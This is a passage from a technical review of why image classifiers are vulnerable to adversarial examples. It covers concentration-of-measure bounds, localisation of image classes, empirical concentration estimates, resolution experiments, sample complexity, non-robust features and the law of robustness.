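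In return, the theorem covers many more kinds of data. For example, it applies to any input whose values are independent, whatever their distributions, when distance is measured by the number of values changed. If a classifier on such data has 1% error, changing 169 of 3,072 values is enough to make it err on 99% of inputs. With 150,528 values, as in a 224 by 224 colour image, changing 1,178 is enough, so the share falls from 5.5% to 0.8%. These figures don't apply directly to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

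### A changed label is not always a mistake

The four results differ in the data they allow and in what they count as a successful attack.

| Result | Assumption about the data | Successful attack | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Wrong label for the altered input | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density on the unit cube | Label other than the original class | Yes |
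| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth generator with Gaussian inputs | Label other than the classifier's first one | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Wrong label for the altered input | No |

Mahloujifar and colleagues also extend their argument to changed predictions in an appendix, and that version can cover a perfect classifier.

A theorem that covers perfect classifiers establishes less about each altered input, even though it looks stronger. When a perfect classifier changes its label, the new label is correct, so the altered input is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. To conclude that a classifier makes mistakes, one must also know that changes of size ε preserve the true class.

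Human vision can give a reason to doubt that the assumptions of Fawzi and colleagues' theorem hold for natural images. If people's labels define the true classes, human vision is one of the classifiers the theorem covers. Under its assumptions, nearly every image would then be close to one that people label differently. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with a very large d. The same reasoning applies to U in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem.

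The error-region theorems avoid this difficulty because every altered input they count is one the classifier gets wrong. They depend instead on the classifier already making some errors, as every practical image classifier does.

### What is left for tuning

Where the assumptions hold, these limits apply whatever the learning rate, architecture or training method, because the proofs do not depend on how the classifier's boundary was produced. Shafahi and colleagues' formula contains only the attacker's distance ε and the class's maximum density U, and changing the network's settings affects neither.

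Settings can still move a classifier closer to the limit. On the concentric spheres, the trained networks were already near it, so the errors could be pushed farther away only by making fewer of them, which the table above shows increases the distance only slightly. For images from Fawzi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generator, the limit was so far above the measured values that better settings or adversarial training could still help considerably. Their analysis suggests aiming for boundaries that are flat in terms of the vectors z, since a classifier with such boundaries reaches the limit. Splitting the classes into many small, separate regions makes a classifier easier to fool.

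A developer can also change the problem itself, for instance by lowering the resolution of the input. This changes both n and the distribution of the data, so a different limit applies. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that lowering the resolution could improve robustness, as long as it doesn't raise U much or reduce accuracy.

The theorems prove only that the altered inputs exist. Finding them could still take too much computation, and settings that cause an attack to miss them can raise measured robustness even where true robustness is at its limit. For inputs with independent values, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that find such inputs for any classifier whose error rate is not negligibly small, in running time that grows only as a power of n.

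## Whether the impossibility proofs apply to real images

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about the unit cube applies to every classifier, but it is informative only if each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. Photographs are not spread that widely, because their neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whereas a random point in the cube looks like television static.

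### A tightly packed class weakens the bound

The theorem's guarantee at l2 distance ε is 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), so it weakens as the class's maximum density U rises. If the class fills a smaller cube with sides half as long, for example, it occupies a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the full cube. Its average density there is 2ⁿ, so U is at least 2ⁿ.

For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and 2ⁿ is about 10⁹²⁵, so the guarantee stays below zero until ε reaches about 26. The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An ε of 26 is a root-mean-square change of 120 levels on the 0–255 scale, and an ε of 27.7 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

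Adding pixels doesn't extend the guarantee to smaller root-mean-square changes. If a class occupies a fraction e^(−λn) of the cube, the formula gives a positive number only when πε² exceeds roughly λn. The guarantee therefore covers only root-mean-square changes above about √(λ/π). In the example, λ is ln 2, or 0.69, so the threshold is 0.47 of the range from black to white.

Shafahi and colleagues recognise that images may lie on a low-dimensional surface with no volume, which would make U infinite. They suggest thickening the surface by adding random noise to each pixel, then applying the theorem to the thickened class. This makes U finite, but with noise of up to 8/255 in either direction, U could still be close to 16ⁿ, and the guarantee would begin at a change of about 0.94 per value.

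A guarantee below zero doesn't make a class safe. It means only that this theorem gives no information about it.

### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, for all but a share δ of inputs, it gives the correct label to the input and to every point within l2 distance ε of it.

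They prove that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. In symbols, a class with distribution q is localised if some set S satisfies

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and Vol(S) ≤ C·e^(−nε).

Here C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues call such a distribution "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed it "localised" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which is about distances between sets.

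The proof rests on how little of a high-dimensional region lies deep inside it:

1. Take a class that the classifier labels robustly, and let A be the region with that label. Let S be the points of A that are more than ε from its edge.
2. Robustness means that at least 1 − δ of the class lies in S.
3. Shrinking a ball of radius 1 by ε leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem implies that no other region inside the unit ball keeps a larger share.
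4. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is at most e^(−nε), S is as small as the definition requires.

This requirement is mild at the usual perturbation budgets. The cube of CIFAR-10 images fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so scaling that ball to radius 1 reduces an l2 budget of 0.5 to 0.018. The class then has to fit into about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume that carries its label, far more than the 10⁻⁹²⁵ in the earlier example.

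Localisation isn't enough on its own, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region and no classifier could tell them apart. Pal and colleagues' stronger condition also separates the classes. Each class k needs a set Sₖ such that

qₖ(Sₖ) ≥ 1 − δ and qₖ(all points within 2ε of any other class's set) ≤ γ.

If nearly all of each class lies in its own set, and almost none of it lies within 2ε of another class's set, then an (ε, δ + γ)-robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to that class's set and everything within ε of it. The gap has to be 2ε so that the enlarged sets don't overlap.

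One of their examples has two classes on a sphere. The first lies within 0.1 of a point P, with infinite density at P, and the second is spread over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information about the first class, and a single flat cut separates the two classes robustly. In another example, the classes are thin slabs that cross at right angles. Only points near the crossing are vulnerable, and they make up at most about 2ε of the total in any number of dimensions.

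These results prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general way to find it. Pal and colleagues built one for classes that lie near low-dimensional flat subspaces. It reconstructs each input from a few training images and takes the label from them. The label is guaranteed to stay the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, which can extend far in some directions.

The test used MNIST digits scaled to length 1 and attacks confined to these polyhedra. A network protected by randomized smoothing fell below 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, at a distance of about 0.4. The comparison favours the new classifier, because the attacks stayed where its label can't change. Still, the classifier is a working example of robustness gained from the structure of the data.

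### Estimating concentration from real images

Localisation weakens the unit-cube theorem, but the theorems about a classifier's errors can still hold. Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres have no volume in the 500-dimensional space around them, so both classes are as localised as they could be. Even so, any classifier with a measurable error rate had errors close to most points. The theorems about errors depend on how quickly a set of errors grows when it expands, and this has to be measured separately from localisation.

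Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated it from image datasets. The quantity they wanted is

h(α, ε) = inf { μ(E_ε) : μ(E) ≥ α },

where E is a set of errors, E_ε is that set with everything within ε of it, and μ is probability. It is the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier can have if it already errs on a share α of unaltered inputs.

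Nobody can search every possible set E, so they restricted the search. For l∞ attacks, the method works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the most densely packed ones.
2. Group these into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as an error, adjusting how many images to keep until the errors make up at least α of the data.
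4. Expand the error set by ε and count the test images it now covers.

A better set may exist outside the restricted search, so apart from sampling error, the result can only overstate the harm that concentration makes unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, an error set covering 5.9% of test images grew to cover 18.1% with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Mahloujifar and colleagues then set α close to the clean error of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, they estimated the limit at 8.3%, while the network's error under attack was 10.7%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 29.2% and 53.0%. The MNIST network looked close to the limit, but concentration left much of the CIFAR-10 network's weakness unexplained.

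The box method badly overstated the effect of concentration. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces and tested both methods on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, for which theory gives the right answer. An error set covering 5% of that data should grow to 26.0% at ε = 1. Half-spaces gave 26.4% and boxes gave 89.8%.

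Half-spaces can expand slowly. For example, a classifier might err on exactly the darkest 5% of photographs. An l∞ budget of 8/255 can change an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, so an attacker can reach the error set only from images that were already nearly dark enough. Prescott and colleagues searched for half-spaces like this, along directions in which the images vary a lot but a small change to each pixel moves an image only slightly.

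The table shows how far the error set grew on test images under each method.

| Dataset | l∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.2% | 1.3% to 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% to 18.1% | 5.2% to 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% to 28.8% | 5.2% to 7.3% |

The MNIST network therefore probably appeared close to the limit because of the boxes. On CIFAR-10, concentration has to raise the error rate by only about 1 percentage point at 8/255. The attack raises it by 18 points for the strongest network on RobustBench, which makes a similar number of errors on unaltered images. This is good evidence that concentration is not what limits that network's robustness.

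These estimates, however, describe a hypothetical classifier that errs only on the darkest photographs or some similar set. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the calculation ignores the labels, so shuffling the classes would not change the result. They prove that when the data form two equal Gaussian clusters, one per class, the slowest-growing error set lies at the far end of a cluster, where points are easiest to classify. Real classifiers make most of their errors near the boundary between classes.

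Zhang and Evans therefore required the error set to contain ambiguous images. They measured ambiguity with the dataset from Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, which records how a group of people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's label uncertainty is

1 − (share choosing the assigned label) + (share choosing the most popular other label).

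If 60% of people call an image a cat, 30% call it a dog and the assigned label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.7. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the assigned label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one.

The images that leading networks misclassified had much higher label uncertainty than random sets of images. When Zhang and Evans required the hypothetical error set to have similarly high uncertainty, the highest achievable robustness was much lower than in the earlier estimates and closer to what trained networks achieve. Because they based this requirement on the errors of existing networks, this lower maximum applies to classifiers that err on the same kinds of images, and a classifier with different errors could exceed it.

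### Dimension without new detail

The benchmarks in these estimates contain only small images, so they can't show how resolution affects robustness. To test this, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that any limit on robustness at l2 distance ε for the original digits becomes the same limit at distance bε for the enlarged ones. The l2 norm of every image also grows b-fold, so the allowed change per pixel stays the same, and the extra dimensions alone don't make robustness harder to achieve.

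Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, withstanding perturbations about twice as large in l2 distance each time the image width doubled. So a trained network can become more vulnerable as dimension increases even when the best possible classifier doesn't.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 by 56 images of digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U.

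### The same photographs at several resolutions

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike high-resolution photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 values per image. They used three datasets:

- **VegSeed:** 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30:** 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
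- **ResynthDB:** 17,411 artificial images, where the task is to name which of ten image generators made each one.

To measure localisation, they drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the principal components (the uncorrelated directions in which the images vary). They then computed λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of input values, so a typical side of the box has length e^(−λ). This calculation needs more than n images per class, so they used resolutions of only 32 to 96 pixels and created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals.

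| Dataset | λ at 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Every average is above 0.69, the value in the earlier example where a class filled 2⁻ⁿ of the cube. At λ = 0.80, the unit-cube guarantee applies only to changes of about 0.5 per value or more, and at λ = 2.91 the threshold rises to about 0.96. The premise that density stays bounded as dimension grows therefore looks wrong for these images.

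The increase in λ with resolution is less certain than its value at low resolution. At 32 pixels there are about ten images for every input value, but at 96 pixels there is barely more than one. With so few images, some sides of the box come out too short by chance. For independent, normally distributed data, this would add roughly 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels. The images here are altered copies of a few hundred originals, so they aren't independent, and the effect could be larger. If a class doesn't fill its box, however, λ is an underestimate.

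Much of the localisation is also shared by all the images, whatever their class. A box around the whole VegSeed dataset had λ = 0.43 at 32 pixels and 2.31 at 96. The average class had a λ that was higher by 0.37 at 32 pixels and by 0.60 at 96, and this difference grew much less than the λ in the table. This matters because a robust classifier needs the classes to be separate from each other as well as small.

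### Attacks became easier as resolution rose

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained four kinds of network (MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pre-trained image model) at each of the four main resolutions. Each had four versions, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that compressed or denoised images before classifying them. This made 192 trained networks across the three datasets.

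The attack was PGD with an l2 budget too large to limit it in practice. It took up to 5,000 small steps, stopping once the network misclassified the image, and the researchers tuned the step size to keep the change small. They recorded the mean squared change per value needed to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts this to a root-mean-square change on the 0–255 scale, for the most robust network at each resolution.

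| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In mean squared terms, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, all 32 combinations of network and defence were easier to fool at 400 pixels than at 64.

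"Easier" here refers to the change per value. The total l2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from about 0.9 to 1.2 on ResynthDB. The mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the required l2 length had stayed constant, as the unit-cube theorem predicts for a bounded density, and not at all if the images had behaved like enlarged digits. The measured results lie between the two.

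Some of the fall may come from the adversarial training, which used 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an l2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, the total change could be no more than 2, which is much weaker per pixel in a large image. Scaling the training attack to the resolution might have produced more robust networks at 400 pixels. The weaker training attack couldn't explain the trend in the ordinarily trained networks, though.

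The high-resolution networks usually made fewer mistakes on unaltered images, so they could still classify more images correctly than the low-resolution networks when the changes were very small.

Targeted attacks, which force a particular wrong label, followed the same pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change a targeted attack needs, relative to an untargeted one, vanishes as dimension grows, if each label covers at least a fixed share of the cube and the class density is bounded. Their measurements cast doubt on the density condition. In the experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack, averaged over targets, fell from 3.8 to 2.3 times that for an untargeted attack on VegSeed and from 3.6 to 2.6 times on Food-30. On ResynthDB the ratio rose from 3.5 to 3.9, although the absolute difference shrank on all three datasets.

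Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open. The theorems imply that attacks get easier with dimension, but the images violate a condition the proofs require, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Localisation alone doesn't show that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be separated, and they consider that intractable to check for real images. The theorems cover every classifier, but the experiments cover only neural networks, so the trend could come from the geometry of the data or from how these networks work and learn.

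### Human vision as a robust classifier

People recognise photographs despite changes that make most networks misclassify them. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a robust, though imperfect, classifier for natural images. If they are right, their theorem implies that natural images are localised.

But nobody can compute the gradients of a human brain, so an attacker can only make images that fool networks and show them to people, which is a transfer-based attack. Resisting such attacks is weak evidence of robustness even for a network, as Burkard and Lagesse's tuned digit network showed. A search aimed at a particular person might find changes that fool them and that nobody has tried.

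Small changes to an image can also sway people. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test of attacked CIFAR-10 images, human raters averaged only about 64% correct, although the attack had targeted a network, not people. They still did far better than the network, but the comparison favours people because the test included only images that the network had got wrong.

Whether people are robust also depends on how an image's true class is defined. If human judgement decides it, a picture of a cat altered so that most people see a dog counts as a dog, and those people have made no error. Testing human robustness therefore requires a standard that doesn't depend on how people see the altered image, such as the original image's label.

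Certified classifiers avoid these problems because their guarantees don't depend on any attack. Pal and colleagues also cite these classifiers as evidence that robust classification is possible on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the certified radii are small, so they imply only mild localisation. If human vision were robust to larger worst-case changes, that would imply much stronger localisation, but the available tests can't establish whether it is.

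## Causes in the data, the network and the training process

Concentration of measure accounts for only about one percentage point of the error under attack on CIFAR-10. Researchers have looked for the causes of the rest in the training data, the network, and the way training selects one of the many networks that fit the data.

### Robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argue that a dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. They prove this for simple data in which each input has d values and a class y of +1 or −1. The input equals y times a fixed, unknown vector θ, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value. θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size.

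A learner can classify such data from one training example (x, y) by using yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3.7. The noise in any single value is typically much larger than the signal, but most of it cancels when the classifier adds up all 3,072 values, so the classifier labels about 99.99% of new inputs correctly.

An l∞ attacker can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise in the learned weights doesn't cancel in that sum. Weights learned from one example average 3.1 in absolute value, although the true weights are all 1. Averaging yx over more examples removes much of this noise. The table gives the result for ε = 0.5.

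| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 99.99% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.7 | over 99.99% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.3 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues show that, in general, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if σ is at most a constant times the fourth root of d. Robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, to within a factor of log d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. With too few examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error of almost 50% under attack, no better than always giving the same answer.

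The proof uses the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ after training. Given the training examples, the learner's best prediction for a new input is a Gaussian cloud around a point z for class +1 and around −z for class −1. If there are few examples, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract z from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1, so that the two clouds coincide. The same two shifts work against every classifier trained on those examples, which would also explain why attacks transfer between networks.

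The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose values are all exactly +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robust accuracy. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. (It protects against l∞ changes only. Tramèr and Boneh found that thresholds of this kind masked the gradients of their digit network under l2 attacks.)

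The experiments on photographs fit the theory. As the training set of SVHN house numbers grew, accuracy on clean images stopped improving well before accuracy on attacked images did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficult part of learning robust classifiers, and stresses the amount of training data. It uses networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which makes robustness easy to certify.

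The lower bound may not apply to real photographs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their noise level could be too high for real images, or that a network could have built-in assumptions, such as convolution, that suit photographs and rule out most other possibilities for θ. On this account, the architecture and the amount of data matter most, and the learning rate matters only if it changes what the network learns from each example.

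### Accuracy can conflict with robustness

More data can't help if the most accurate classifier is fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this can happen. Its inputs resemble those in Tramèr and Boneh's task, with one strong feature and many weak ones that a small l∞ change reverses. The strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, and the weak ones together identify the class more than 99% of the time.

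Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of unaltered inputs. An attacker takes an input from class +1 with a correct strong feature and reverses its weak features, so that it looks exactly like an unaltered input from class −1 with a wrong strong feature. Only 5% of class −1 inputs look like that, so a classifier with 1% error can answer +1 on at most a fifth of them. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that have a correct strong feature. Those inputs are 95% of the total, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

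With 4% error on unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points, even with unlimited data.

Tsipras and colleagues also show that, on these data, a linear classifier that minimises an ordinary loss has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. One that minimises the loss under attack has 95% accuracy on both measures. Even a perfect optimiser would return the fragile classifier in ordinary training, because that classifier has the lower ordinary loss.

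Networks trained on photographs show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a curve to their accuracy and the l∞ distance needed to fool them. On that curve, the distance falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the curve describes existing models, and a better training method could produce models that are much harder to fool at the same accuracy.

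Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images, because the classes are well separated. If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate. It is also perfectly robust to changes smaller than r, because the changed input is still closer to its own class than to any other. This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example, where the classes overlap.

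The table gives the smallest l∞ distances that Yang and colleagues found between images with different labels, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They left out a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets.

| Dataset | Two training images | A test and a training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.031 |
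| SVHN | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget. This is good evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these datasets, but weaker evidence about how hard robustness is to learn. Two different photographs nearly always have some pixel that differs a lot, whatever they show, so most sets of randomly labelled photographs would pass the same test. The robust classifier in the proof also has to be built from every possible image in each class. If it is built from only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may be inaccurate on new photographs.

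Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the remaining gap. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 93% accurate on attacked training images but 44% on attacked test images. When they added dropout, an ordinary setting, to TRADES at β = 6, accuracy under PGD rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. With plain adversarial training, dropout made no real difference to robustness on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack stayed below 3% on both datasets. A setting that improves generalisation can therefore reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness, but only if the training objective already includes the attack.

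### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain a version of the weak features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if f(x) tends to have the same sign as the class y, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows. Useful features that fail the second test are non-robust. People may not notice them, but they help predict the class, so training a network for accuracy favors their use.

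Their main experiment trains a network on images whose labels all look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a wrong target class for each training image, and use PGD with an l2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the image to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. To a person, the image still shows a dog, but its label now says "frog".
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

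Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, they chose the target at random, so the label had almost no relation to what a person sees in the image and was only occasionally correct. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every dog image was labelled as a frog. A network that learned the visible shapes from this second version would classify ordinary dogs as frogs and score close to zero.

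| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so the small perturbations must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained network instead, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% when the target was the next class.

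A second experiment tried instead to remove the fragile features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the training image. Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under attack at an l2 budget of 0.25. Under attack at the same budget, ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% accuracy and adversarial training on them gave 82.5%. So changing the data alone can make ordinary training much more robust, although the developer needs an adversarially trained network to make that change.

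Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a partial flaw in the random-target experiment. PGD may add faint traces of robust features to the altered images, and even faint traces can help a classifier when the labels are random. A linear classifier that used only provably robust features, trained on the random-target images, reached 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. When trained on the next-class images, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7% result. The next-class experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

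Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that many adversarial examples don't depend on such features. His attack searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained from different random weights, still give the correct label. At an l2 budget of 2.5, the attack fooled the chosen network 99.3% of the time, but only 1.7% of the images also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% of standard PGD images. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with his images, the new network got only 2.8% of ordinary images right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes with their wrong labels.

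Nakkiran's second example has no fragile features in the data. The images are nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple rule is robust to l∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 could then change its prediction for nearly every test image. To fit a mislabelled white image, the network has to change its prediction abruptly somewhere among the correctly labelled white images. After one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was robust.

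Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They argued that fixing the errors of individual networks would leave the fragile features in place. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile features from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, and calls only the second kind "adversarial bugs".

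Early stopping can prevent a network from fitting mislabelled images, which was enough in Nakkiran's example. But it can't make a network ignore a fragile feature that predicts the class on nearly every image, unless training ends before the network becomes accurate. Adversarial training can make a network ignore such features, and its perturbation budget determines which ones are too fragile to use.

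### Random networks are already easy to fool

A network can be fragile before it has seen any data. Take a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units and an input of d values, each about 1 in size. As is usual, the initial weights are random and small enough that each unit receives a total input of about 1, whatever the value of d. The output is

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ holds the weights into unit j and aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random. The sign of f gives the class.

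About half of the units are active for any input. Averaging over the random weights gives a typical output of 0.71 and a gradient with an l2 norm of about 0.71, so a step of length 1 against the gradient is enough to bring a typical output to zero. The input has a length of √d, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the step is less than 2% as long as the image. Such a short step turns very few units on or off in a wide network, so the gradient barely changes along the step.

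The effect of an l∞ attack depends on the l1 norm of the gradient, which grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension. Changing each input value by about 1.25/√d is enough to cancel a typical output. If values run from −1 to 1, this is about 3 levels on the 0–255 scale for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4 of a level for a 224 by 224 colour image. Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues base an explanation of adversarial examples on this growth.

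Shrinking all the weights together doesn't move the decision boundary, just as in a linear classifier. This may be one reason why Burkard and Lagesse found that the weight initialization method had no significant effect.

The calculation reveals little about the effect of training, which is meant to make the weights less random. In Shafahi and colleagues' test with enlarged digits, only the ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool as the images grew. The growth in vulnerability with dimension therefore seems to be a starting condition that ordinary training doesn't remove but that a network can overcome. Lowering the resolution would also reduce vulnerability, but some detail would be lost.

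### The law of robustness

A network may also have too few weights to fit its data smoothly. The law of robustness, due to Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, concerns a function's Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. Suppose a family of functions has p adjustable parameters, and one of them fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

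L ≥ √(nd/p).

A rough argument shows where the three numbers come from. If the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1 and their distribution is concentrated, the output of any one function varies by only about L/√d over most inputs. Such a flat function can barely follow random errors in the labels, and the chance that it matches the errors on n examples is about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to match by chance. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

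CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 1 million weights that fitted noisy labels would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about 12, while one with 154 million could in principle have a constant of about 1. Roughly n parameters would be enough to fit the labels without the smoothness requirement, so requiring smoothness multiplies the number of parameters needed by about d. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) similarly concludes from Schmidt and colleagues' theorem and later geometric work that robust models need both a lot of data and a lot of parameters.

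The law gives only a minimum for L, and training can end far above it, so a large network isn't guaranteed to be robust. A high L doesn't prove that most images have adversarial examples nearby, because L measures only the steepest slope anywhere, and the function could be flat around nearly all the data. The numbers for CIFAR-10 are only illustrative, since photographs may behave as if they had far fewer than 3,072 dimensions, which would lower the bound.

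The bound applies only to a network that fits the noise in its labels, as Nakkiran's ResNet did. A developer can avoid that condition by cleaning the labels or stopping training early. Otherwise, width and depth are the settings that matter, because they determine the number of parameters, p. More training images raise the number of parameters that a smooth fit needs, but according to Schmidt and colleagues they also make robust features easier to learn.

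### Features that share the same neurons

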